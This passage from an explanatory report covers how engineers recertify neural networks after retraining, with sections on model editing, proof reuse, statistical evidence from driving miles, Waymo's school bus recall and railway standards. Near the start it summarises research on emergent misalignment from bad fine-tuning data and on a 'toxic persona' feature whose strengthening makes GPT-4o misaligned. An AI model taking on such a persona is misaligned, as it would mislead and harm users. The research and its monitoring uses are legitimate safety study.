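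A door network retrained on correctly labelled images of snow is unlikely to show anything like emergent misalignment, which in these experiments came from bad training data. But even though all the new training images contain snow, the engineers cannot assume that the update changes the network's output only for snowy images.

### Linking behaviour to components and editing it

The best-supported links between a network's behaviour and its components involve patterns of internal values, not individual weights. Wang and colleagues used a second network to split GPT-4o's internal values into 2.1 million features, each active only some of the time. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened them. Ten strongly influenced misalignment. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed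 misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and observed the result. The feature also distinguished misaligned from aligned models and sometimes signalled misalignment before ordinary tests did. Engineers could monitor such a feature after each update, but they would still not know which answers had changed, so they would not have an impact set. They would also need to know which behaviour to worry about before they could look for its features.

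Model editing attempts a local change more directly. Instead of retraining, researchers find the weights that seem to store a fact and change those. If a footballer changes clubs, the edit should also update facts that depend on the club, such as the league, but not the player's nationality. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights.

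| | Average of the five methods |
|---|---|
| Related facts that updated correctly | 62.5% |
| Nearby facts that should have stayed the same but became wrong | 64.7% |

The second figure is in effect a rate of negative flips among the facts closest to the edit, where damage is most likely. Huang and colleagues developed a method that plans the related and unrelated facts together and rejects an edit if the plan looks too risky. It improved their measures of both by at least 7 percent, but many errors remained.

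*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) came closer to producing an impact set. Its method, CLaRE, compares the values that two facts produce at one layer of the network. If the values are similar, editing one fact is likely to disturb the other, even if the facts are about unrelated subjects, such as politics and music. The researchers calculated these similarities for 11,427 facts without making any edits, then compared some of the predictions with the effects of real edits. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation was between about 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 would mean that CLaRE ranked the effects in the right order.

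This result is promising because engineers could make the prediction before the change, as they do when they follow trace links. It has three limitations for safety work. Baser and colleagues chose pairs of facts to cover a wide range of effects, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would. They measured how much the model's output shifted, not whether a correct answer became wrong. They also edited single facts, whereas retraining on thousands of snowy images has no single starting point from which to measure similarity.

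### Keeping the effects of an update small

Engineers can also reduce an update's effect on old behaviour, for example by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), large systems that keep learning while in service almost always restrict updates to adapters or a few layers, so that they lose less of what they learned earlier.

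An adapter's additional weights can influence every output, so using one does not confine the change in behaviour. Domingues and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with adapters, and Rao and colleagues did so with an adapter of the smallest possible kind. Subramanian and colleagues looked for critical positions within adapter updates and found that blocking the 1,000 largest changes made no difference to accuracy, so checking only the largest changes would not be enough.

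The train's builder could confine the change in behaviour by switching on a snow adapter only when a separate sensor detects snow. In dry weather the network would calculate exactly what it did before, so the old results for dry-weather images would remain valid. The engineers would have to verify the sensor and the switch, but these are conventional parts with their own requirements.

Training can also discourage negative flips directly. Yan and colleagues proposed "focal distillation", which penalises the new network for departing from the old one's outputs, with a larger penalty where the old network was right. They compared it with two alternatives when retraining a network of the same type:

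| Method | New network's error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Extra weight on images that the old network got right | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Groups of networks, averaging their outputs | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Focal distillation avoided more than 60 percent of the negative flips with almost no loss of accuracy. The groups did better, but they had about 15 times as many weights, which may be too much for a computer on a train. None of the methods that Yan and colleagues tested eliminated negative flips, and even a rate of 1.7 percent would mean 170 new mistakes on ten thousand images. Researchers have continued to develop such methods, for example in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

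The kind of mistake also matters. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes an update that can replace an answer only with a refusal to answer. It can therefore lose correct answers without introducing wrong ones, and the researchers adjust it to limit that loss. The train's builder could likewise let an update change "clear" to "not sure" but never "blocked" to "clear". If the doors stay open whenever the network is not sure, new errors can delay the train but cannot close the doors on someone the old network would have detected. However, the builder could not then correct false alarms in snow, which may have been the reason for the update.

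Engineers can check for the remaining flips before release. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends an impact analysis for every safety-relevant change to a learning robot, followed by targeted regression tests if the change is minor. Since engineers can't tell from the weights which tests to target, they can group the tests by situation instead. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) applies this idea to software that sorts documents. Its method blocks a retrained version if the score falls for any class the operator has marked as critical, or if the version does worse on a fixed set of examples kept out of training. A similar rule for the door network could use separate scores for children, wheelchairs and trapped straps. But a class's score can stay the same while one mistake replaces another, so the engineers should also examine each negative flip.

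In the two-unit braking network, engineers can work out which tests to rerun. The change lowers y by 0.1 × h2. With readings between 0 and 2, h2 is at most 2, so y falls by at most 0.2. The vehicle still brakes if the old y was above 0.2, and still does not brake if it was 0 or less. Only tests with x1 above x2 and an old y between 0 and 0.2 could have a different result. Inputs in that range make up 4.8 percent of all possible inputs, and the change alters the braking decision for about half of them. The engineers can keep all the other test results without tracing the weight to any requirement.

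This calculation is simple because only one weight changed, and it feeds directly into the output. When a large network is retrained, changes in the early layers pass through all the later ones, and a simple bound may become too large to exclude any tests. Limiting how much the weights may change can help. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) used such limits to preserve proved properties through four rounds of retraining.

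## Reusing a proof after a neural network is updated

In the two-unit braking network, a short calculation showed which old decisions a changed weight could affect. It covered every input in a range, whereas a test covers only one. Researchers in neural network verification analyze larger networks this way, using software that either proves a property for every input in a range or finds an input that violates it. If engineers can reuse such a proof after updating a network, they have something close to incremental recertification without having to link any weight to a requirement.

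### What the tools prove

A verification problem consists of a network f, a region of inputs and a description of safe outputs. The tool has to show that

for every input x in the region, f(x) is safe.

Researchers often test their tools on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020, *ReluDiff*). It scores five actions: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The action with the lowest score becomes the advice to the pilot. Each network has 300 units in six layers between input and output, and about 13,000 weights.

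An engineer might want to prove that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. This property is easy to write down because a range for each of the network's five inputs fully describes the situation.

### Interval bounds and branch and bound

The simplest method is to calculate a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value, one layer at a time. For the lower bound, the tool multiplies positive weights by the lower bounds of their inputs and negative weights by the upper bounds. Before its update, the braking network calculated y = h1 − 0.5 × h2, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and the vehicle braked if y was above 0. Suppose it must always brake when x1 is between 1 and 2 and x2 is between 0.6 and 1. Then h1 is at least 0.6 and h2 is at most 1.4, so y is at least 0.6 − 0.5 × 1.4 = −0.1. This bound doesn't prove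 the property, but it doesn't disprove it either, because h1 is lowest when x1 is 1 and h2 is highest when x1 is 2. The real minimum of y is 0.4, so the property holds.

Branch and bound deals with such gaps:

1. Calculate a bound for the whole region.
2. If the bound proves the property, stop. If the tool finds a real input that violates the property, report it.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two and repeat the procedure for each part.

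Here, one split is enough:

| Range of x1 | Lowest h1 | Highest h2 | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Splitting the inputs is too slow for images with thousands of pixels. Tools for image networks usually split on the state of a unit instead, with one case where its sum is negative and another where it is not. With n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ cases, so a tool may never finish if its splits are poorly chosen.

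### Reusing the search tree

The splits form a tree, with the whole region at the root and the parts that needed no further splitting at the leaves. The leaves cover the whole region whatever the weights are, so engineers can start from the old leaves when they verify the updated network. When the 0.5 in the braking network becomes 0.6, the bounds for the two halves fall to 0.06 and 0.26. Both are still above 0, so the proof takes two calculations instead of three.

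Reusing an outdated tree can waste time but can't produce a false proof, because the tool calculates new bounds for every leaf. If the weight had risen to 0.7, the bound for the first half would have been −0.03, and the tool would have had to split that half again. The old tree is enough as long as the weight stays below 0.5 + 0.15 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.67.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar limit for changes to a network's last layer and presents IVAN, a tool that reuses old trees. IVAN also removes splits that barely improved the bounds the first time. In the paper's worked example, verifying the updated network from scratch takes nine bound calculations. Starting from the old leaves takes five, and removing an unhelpful split reduces this to three.

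IVAN was tested on ACAS Xu and on image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 units, after their weights were rounded to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers to make the networks run faster. It was on average 3.8 times as fast as starting the proofs from scratch for ACAS Xu and 2.4 times as fast for the image classifiers. In the best case it cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. It slightly slowed proofs that were already quick.

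When Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight by 2 percent, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2 times as fast as starting from scratch on the five image classifiers. At 10 percent, it was slower on four of the five. They argue that even the 2 percent change alters a network more than ordinary fine-tuning does. But they tested rounding and random noise rather than retraining, so the speedup for a door network retrained on snow is uncertain.

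### Bounding the difference between two networks

Engineers can also prove that the new network stays close to the old one by bounding the difference between their outputs on the same input. In the braking example, the new y minus the old y is −0.1 × h2, which lies between −0.14 and 0. The old proof showed that y was at least 0.15, so the new y must be at least 0.01, and the vehicle still brakes. Comparing the two networks' separate output ranges gives a much looser bound because it ignores that both receive the same input. The interval bounds put the old y between −0.1 and 2 and the new y between −0.24 and 2, which only shows that the difference lies between −2.24 and 2.1.

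ReluDiff tracks the difference between the original and updated networks through every layer. At each unit, it combines the differences from earlier layers with the effect of the weights that changed in the current layer. Paulsen and colleagues rounded the weights of 49 networks from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and tried to prove that the scores changed by less than a set amount. For ACAS Xu, whose scores range from −0.5 to 0.5, the limit was 0.05. ReluDiff solved 745 of 842 problems, while neither of two general tools solved more than 413. Those tools could not even prove that a network was equivalent to an identical copy.

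The largest network had 4,096 units and recognised handwritten digits. For this network, ReluDiff succeeded on all 100 images when only three pixels could vary, but on only 22 when every pixel could vary slightly.

A small change in the scores can still change a decision if the top two scores are close. If no score moves by more than 0.05, the gap between any two scores changes by at most 0.1, so the decision stays the same wherever the old gap between the top two was larger than 0.1. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this rule to transfer a guarantee between a network and a pruned version with some weights removed.

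In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) improved on ReluDiff with a tool called VeryDiff. VeryDiff describes possible values with zonotopes, geometric shapes that preserve some of the relationships between values that depend on the same input. They tested it on pruned networks, some of which they had also trained further. For ACAS Xu, VeryDiff proved that the scores stayed close in 150 cases, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general tool. For handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved this in 352 cases, compared with 175 for α,β-CROWN.

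Tracking differences did not help prove the stronger property that both networks always choose the same class. Near the boundary between two classes, the original network's scores for them are almost equal, so even a tiny difference between the networks could reverse their order. Proving that the networks agree throughout a large region is usually impossible because pruning nearly always changes some decisions.

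Teuber and colleagues therefore required agreement only where the old network was confident. If its confidence in a class is at least δ, the score for that class exceeds every other score by at least

ln(δ ÷ (1 − δ))

At 90 percent confidence, the gap between the top two scores is ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If no score changes by more than 1, the gap can shrink by at most 2, so the new network will choose the same class. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved this kind of agreement in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. Where both succeeded, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast.

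Such a proof rules out negative flips for the inputs it covers. It also guarantees that the new network repeats the old one's confident mistakes, so it doesn't help when the update is meant to correct them. The train's builder, for example, would want the two networks to agree in dry weather but not in snow. Teuber and colleagues also warn that the speedups may shrink as the networks' weights diverge.

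### Checking the old proof layer by layer

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) reuses the ranges that the original proof calculated for each layer. In that proof, every allowed input produces values within the first layer's ranges, any values within those ranges produce values within the second layer's ranges, and so on to a safe output. After retraining, engineers check whether each new layer still maps the old ranges for its inputs into the old ranges for its outputs. If every layer passes, the new network has the same safety property. The checks can run in parallel because none depends on another's result.

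If one layer's values fall outside the ranges in the old proof, engineers can widen that layer's ranges and check whether a later layer brings the values back within its own old ranges. In the worst case, the values leave the old ranges at the first layer and never return, and engineers have to verify the whole network again.

The method also works when the network stays the same but has to handle a wider range of inputs. In an example from Cheng and Yan, two inputs that used to range from −1 to 1 can now reach 1.1. The interval bound for a unit in the second layer rises from 12 to 12.4. But a more exact calculation of the first two layers shows that the unit never exceeds 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still holds.

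The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that followed a track using a camera. Checking wider input ranges took between 0.16 and 5.27 percent of the original verification time, and checking retrained networks took between 4.19 and 37.52 percent. The times for retrained networks include only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the total computing time was longer. The researchers also left the image-processing layers unchanged and verified only the layers after them, largely because the tools could not handle the whole network. The proof therefore applies to values inside the network, not to the camera images.

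*Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* stores similar intermediate results in a certificate for each property. A third party can check the certificate one layer at a time without repeating the verification, which would suit the independent assessor that EN 50716 requires.

### Recent results and the size of the networks

Research from 2025 and 2026 has made the limits of reuse clearer. *MUC-G4* (2025) reports that much of an old proof remained valid after rounding, but that pruning made the search require more computation. It acknowledges that overall performance may be unsatisfactory, largely because of the solver it used. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that records combinations of unit states a tool has already ruled out, so that later searches can skip them. The method handles repeated questions about one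 network, so it doesn't address changed weights.

Reuse can fail even when the weights stay the same. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that store ranges of intermediate values already proved safe and stop early when a new problem's values fall within them. The ranges must be wide enough to cover many problems but narrow enough for the proof to work, and for some networks no small set of ranges does both. Suppose a tool checks the ranges after three of seven layers that take equal time, and a fifth of the problems pass. It saves 1/5 × 4/7, or about 11 percent of the work. If creating and checking the ranges takes more work than that, reuse makes verification slower. Das and colleagues built a tool that predicts whether reuse is worthwhile, and it was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier reuse method.

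General tools can now handle much larger networks than ACAS Xu, at least for some properties. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) calculated bounds for a network with more than a billion weights by dividing it between two graphics processors. But that network had only one layer between input and output, and calculating a bound is easier than proving a useful property. The same technique gave bounds that were off by several hundred for a network with six layers of 256 units. They also completed a proof for a ResNet, a much deeper kind of image classifier, by dividing the weights differently.

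Methods that reuse old proofs have mostly been tried on networks with a few hundred to a few thousand units, so they lag well behind general verification tools. The benchmarks in the 2026 competition for those tools included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and a vision transformer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural network verification as "an open problem". Transformers, the design behind large language models, are especially difficult to verify because they multiply calculated values by each other (*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, 2026).

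The competition also introduced a file format in which one property can refer to several networks. This should make it easier to compare tools that check whether an updated network agrees with the old one.

### Which old evidence a proof can preserve

Reusing a search tree saves only computing time, because verifying the new network from scratch would be just as sound. If verifying from scratch takes an hour, a tool that is 2.4 times as fast saves 35 minutes. This is worthwhile for a team that updates a network every week and has hundreds of properties to prove, but reusing the tree doesn't show which other evidence is still valid.

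A proof that two networks agree can show which test results still count after an update. Suppose engineers prove that an updated collision avoidance network gives the same advice as the old one in every situation within some region. Simulations and flight trials that stayed in that region would have had the same outcomes with the new network, provided it responds just as quickly, so their results still count. Everything outside the region belongs in the impact set. Unlike the Ericsson developers who predicted code changes, these engineers would miss nothing unless the tool made an error. A proof that the outputs are close is weaker, because small differences in steering can add up and take a vehicle somewhere it never went in the trials.

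Errors in the tool are a concern, and the competition's rules deduct 150 points for a wrong answer but give only 10 for a correct one. Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. A network very close to a limit could satisfy a property in exact arithmetic but violate it on a particular processor. As with conventional aircraft software, engineers would have to reconsider the evidence after changing the processor or compiler, even if the weights stayed the same.

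The door network has a more basic problem, which is that no list of pixel ranges can describe a child's hand in a doorway the way five ranges can describe an approaching aircraft. For each of the ten thousand test images, the builder could prove that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. That would cover far more images than rerunning the tests, but none in which the child stands somewhere else. To keep the results of the station trials, the builder would have to prove that the old and new networks agree on every image the camera might record at a platform in dry weather, and nobody knows how to define that set mathematically.

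## Counting old driving miles for new driverless-car software

A driverless car meets far more varied situations than the door network, so proving anything about its behaviour is even harder. Its maker can instead treat its driving as a sample of how the software performs. If the software drives far enough without a serious failure, that record supports a claim about how rarely it fails, without any trace links. After an update, engineers have to decide how much of that record still applies to the new software.

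### The 3/p rule

Suppose a car has a probability p of causing a fatal crash in any given mile, and what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The probability of driving n miles without a fatal crash is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

When np = 3, this is about 5 percent. A car with a rate of p or higher would drive 3/p miles without a fatal crash at most one time in 20. If a car does drive that far without one, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below p. The 3,000 taxi runs that would show a rate below 1 in 1,000 came from the same rule.

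Road traffic in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that a driverless car matches that rate takes 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) made the 275-million-mile estimate famous. It concluded that test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to demonstrate their safety, so test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before cars went on sale. By 2020, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had driven just over 20 million miles autonomously, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

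Aviation has a similar problem. Demonstrating a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, note that Western regulators accept compliance with DO-178C for software instead of asking for such a demonstration.

### Why an update restarts the count

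The rule works only if p stays the same. In the email discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out that the argument assumes that neither the system nor its pattern of use changes. New software may have a different p, so on a strict reading its count starts at zero. The industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions.

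Suppose 3,000 cars each drive 100 miles a day. They need two and a half years to cover 275 million miles. If the company releases new software every eleven weeks, each version covers about 23 million miles, or 8 percent of the requirement, before it is replaced, so no version would ever qualify.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider the strict rule wasteful. A small change can make a system much less reliable, but they argue that this is rare, so the old record remains relevant. It is hard to work out how much that record should count.

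### Starting from a stated confidence

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates these probabilities with new evidence. Few assessors can justify a complete set of starting probabilities. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only a few beliefs, then use the least favourable starting probabilities that fit those beliefs.

Suppose the limit is one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Before any driving, the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times better than that. In the worst case, the other 10 percent belongs to a car just over the limit, because a much more dangerous car would soon reveal itself by crashing. The odds in the car's favour are then 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. Driving 75 million miles without a fatal crash is enough, because the good car would manage it 99 percent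 of the time and the bad one only 47 percent:

9 × 0.99 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 19

The 3/p rule would require 300 million miles for the same limit. The saving comes entirely from the initial 90 percent, which the developers have to justify with other evidence, such as how they designed and tested the software.

### What the new version can inherit

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, extended the method to two versions by adding the assessor's confidence that the new one is no worse than the old. In one example, the assessor is 99 percent sure that an old protection system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90 percent sure that its replacement is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is 11 percent, because the remaining doubt allows for a system that always fails. After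 1,000 successful tests, it drops to 0.104 percent. More tests cannot bring it below 0.1 percent, the failure rate used for the old system, unless the assessor also has some confidence that the old system was perfect.

They also warn against giving the new system the old one's starting probabilities, even if the new system is certain to be better. Suppose the old system either never fails or fails once in 10 uses, with equal probability. If the same were true of the new one, 20 successful tests would reduce its expected failure probability to 1.1 percent. If the new system is better, and either never fails or fails once in 20 uses with equal probability, its expected failure probability after the same tests is 1.3 percent. A fault that causes fewer failures is more likely to go undetected in 20 tests, so passing them is weaker evidence that the system has no fault.

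Salako and colleagues apply the method to driverless cars. Their example moves a car to a new city, but their formulas also cover a new software version. Suppose the assessor is 90 percent confident that each version is a hundred times better than the limit, and 95 percent confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. The least favourable probabilities are then:

| | Old version | New version | Probability |
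|---|---|---|---|
| Both are good | 100 times better than the limit | 100 times better than the limit | 85% |
| The update made a good car bad | Almost perfect | Just over the limit | 5% |
| Both are bad | Just over the limit | Just over the limit | 5% |
| The update repaired a hopeless car | Crashes every mile | 100 times better than the limit | 5% |

One safe mile with the old version rules out the last row, and many more make the third row unlikely. But no amount of driving with the old version can rule out the second row, so the new version still has to drive some miles itself. The formulas give these distances for 95 percent confidence that the new version is within the limit:

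| Old miles without a fatal crash | New miles needed if 95% confident it is no worse | New miles needed if 80% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 81 million | 87 million |
| 100 million | 44 million | 88 million |
| 300 million | 19 million | 90 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million | 97 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million | 188 million |

With 95 percent confidence that the update did not make the car worse, 300 million old miles reduce the new driving required by about three quarters, but with 80 percent confidence they do not reduce it at all. A change impact analysis is supposed to provide that confidence.

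In the last two rows, a longer safe record leads to a stricter requirement, which seems absurd. Salako and colleagues explain that the assessor's stated beliefs allow for a very safe old version with a bad successor. A huge number of safe miles makes it more likely that the old version was almost perfect, and in the worst case, an almost perfect old version is the one that the update made unsafe. An assessor with evidence against this combination could include that evidence in the calculation.

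Salako and colleagues suggest basing the confidence on how often similar changes have made things worse. A company may have such a record for ordinary bug fixes, but it usually can't have one for fatal crashes, because finding out whether each past update raised the fatal crash rate would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The company therefore has to rely on more frequent events, such as minor collisions or failures in simulation, and assume that fatal crashes follow the same pattern.

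More recent work has not removed this difficulty. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates that 1,000 safe driving scenarios in winter can replace about 120 in summer, but it keeps the software the same and leaves updates to future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even cautious calculations can be too optimistic if the records do not distinguish false alarms from missed hazards.

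### Expanding a fleet in steps

Bishop and colleagues ask only how far a fleet can drive before the risk of an accident exceeds an agreed level, a distance they call the confidence horizon. Each accident-free period extends the horizon, which justifies a longer period next time. They call this process "bootstrapping".

Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a car's accident rate is practically zero, and assumes nothing about the rate if it isn't. Once the fleet has driven any distance without an accident, the risk of an accident over the next stretch of the same length is at most 2.6 percent. The fleet could go from one million miles to two million, then to four million, with at most that risk at each step. A larger fleet finishes each stretch sooner, so the company can control the risk by limiting how many cars it adds.

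This approach lets a company start with far fewer than 275 million miles. But the safety of passengers and pedestrians in the first period depends almost entirely on the initial 90 percent. If the company updates the software between steps, the next miles are driven by a different version, and the calculation again requires a reason to believe the update did no harm.

### How Waymo releases software

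Waymo does not wait for any version to complete 275 million miles. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company uses several kinds of safety work to decide on a release, guided by the principle of "avoidance of unreasonable risk". Reviewers approve a release against a set of metrics, and Waymo then monitors whether the cars meet those metrics in service. Its recall filings describe a Field Safety Committee, which can order urgent corrections or restrict where the cars drive, and a Safety Board, which decides on recalls. As with Volvo's updates, no US authority has to approve a release first.

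### The school bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses, following a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

Waymo's release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. An older function makes the car move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove past the bus.

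| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders an urgent correction |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs it on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

After the correction, the car no longer puts clearing the way ahead of waiting for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

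Engineers could have found this by following dependencies from the prediction software to the functions that use it, then testing those functions with a bus that stays in place for a while. The filing does not state which tests Waymo ran. The effect resembled a negative flip, though the filing also does not state whether the new predictions came from retraining a network or from editing code.

Miles driven before the August release could not have revealed the fault, and counting fatal crashes afterwards would not have either, because there were none. When it announced the recall, Waymo said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A car can be much safer than human drivers on average and still become worse around school buses, where a collision could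 kill a child.

The correction also shows how little statistics can contribute to an urgent update. Waymo began installing the correction six days after ordering it, which was enough time to simulate many encounters with school buses but not to collect meaningful evidence about fatal crashes.

### Violations after the correction

Schools in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal school bus passings by Waymo cars in autumn 2025. Five happened after Waymo reassured the schools about software updates in a letter of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five cars may not yet have had the correction, but CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports another incident on 1 December, when all the cars had it.

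At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Testing only the driving software would not have revealed this problem, because the system also includes remote workers.

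In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Violations therefore continued, but the correction may still have had an effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period since then is much longer, so the rate per mile may have fallen. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

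### Later recalls in 2026

Waymo filed two more recalls in 2026 for situations its cars handled badly. In May, it recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In July, it recalled 3,871 because they might drive at speed into freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

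These two recalls cover software going back to March 2022, whereas the school bus recall concerned one faulty release. The weaknesses may therefore have persisted through many updates and many miles. Miles already driven are weak evidence about situations that rarely occurred during them, even when the software stays the same.

Waymo's first response in both cases was to restrict where its cars could drive. For flooding, it used weather controls and map changes while it developed a permanent fix. Engineers can use such restrictions to keep cars out of conditions they handle poorly without retraining anything, but only if they can recognise those conditions in advance. In April Waymo restricted freeway driving after six cars entered construction zones in Phoenix, then lifted the restriction after improving how the cars handled closures. On 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed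 lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, so Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

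## Rules for updating machine-learned components

Waymo decides for itself whether a new version of its software is ready to deploy. A company that retrains a neural network used in an airliner or a main-line train has to satisfy a regulator or an independent assessor, and most of the rules they would apply are still drafts. Regulation is further along for medical devices, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a series of updates before the maker has trained any of them.

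### Railways: "not recommended" from SIL 1 upwards

In one table of EN 50716, CENELEC grades techniques for designing a software architecture at each integrity level. It grades AI and machine learning "NR", for "not recommended", at SIL 1 to SIL 4 and makes no recommendation for or against them at Basic Integrity. A supplier can still use a technique graded NR if it documents its reasons, though the assessor may reject them.

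Annex C.3 of the standard explains that training a network skips the usual step-by-step breakdown of requirements into components, so no links lead from a requirement to the part that fulfils it. The annex also names four problems that neither existing techniques nor those under development can be relied on to solve:

- The training data must be so complete and accurate that the network is unlikely to meet a situation they do not represent.
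- Engineers cannot analyse the trained network's structure, so they do not know how much of it their tests cover.
- The network is useful because it generalises beyond its examples, which makes it hard to check that it has learned the correct function.
- A small change to an image can completely change the result, partly because the network learns correlations and not causes.

All four arise again with every retraining. If the builder of the train door network adds images of snow, its engineers have to show that the enlarged data set represents the platforms where the trains stop, and that the network has not learned to treat any white area as an empty doorway.

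The second problem is somewhat overstated. According to the annex, engineers cannot supplement tests of a trained network with static analysis, but the tools that verified ACAS Xu can statically analyze small networks. The annex's claim still holds for the door network.

Some of the old evidence can still be used after a network is retrained. CENELEC treats the program that trains the network as conventional software and expects suppliers to develop it to the required SIL. The software that runs the trained network is also likely to follow the standard. If neither changes, engineers can keep the evidence for both and concentrate on the new weights.

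The same table recommends "safety bag" techniques at SIL 1 to SIL 4. A safety bag is a separate monitor that blocks unsafe actions, much like the decision module in the Simplex architecture. If the monitor met the SIL on its own, a supplier could argue that the network behind it needs only Basic Integrity, a level at which the table does not discourage machine learning. The argument would not work for a coat strap caught in the train's doors if only the network can detect it.

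### The draft railway amendment of 2026

In April 2026 CENELEC sent its members a draft amendment on AI, with comments due by 26 June. One standards catalogue lists a forecast publication date of April 2027. The draft adds no technical requirements and leaves the "not recommended" grades in place. CENELEC limited it to broadly editorial changes because the railway industry still lacks mature, widely accepted standards for verifying machine learning.

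The main clarification is that the table applies to functions that run on the railway, not directly to the tools engineers use to develop them. A supplier could therefore use a language model to write test cases or draft code, subject to the usual rules for tools. Some of these tools run on cloud models that keep changing, so CENELEC advises suppliers to record the versions of such models and their data, and to consider keeping local copies. Otherwise, engineers who repeat a step a year later could get a different result without knowing why.

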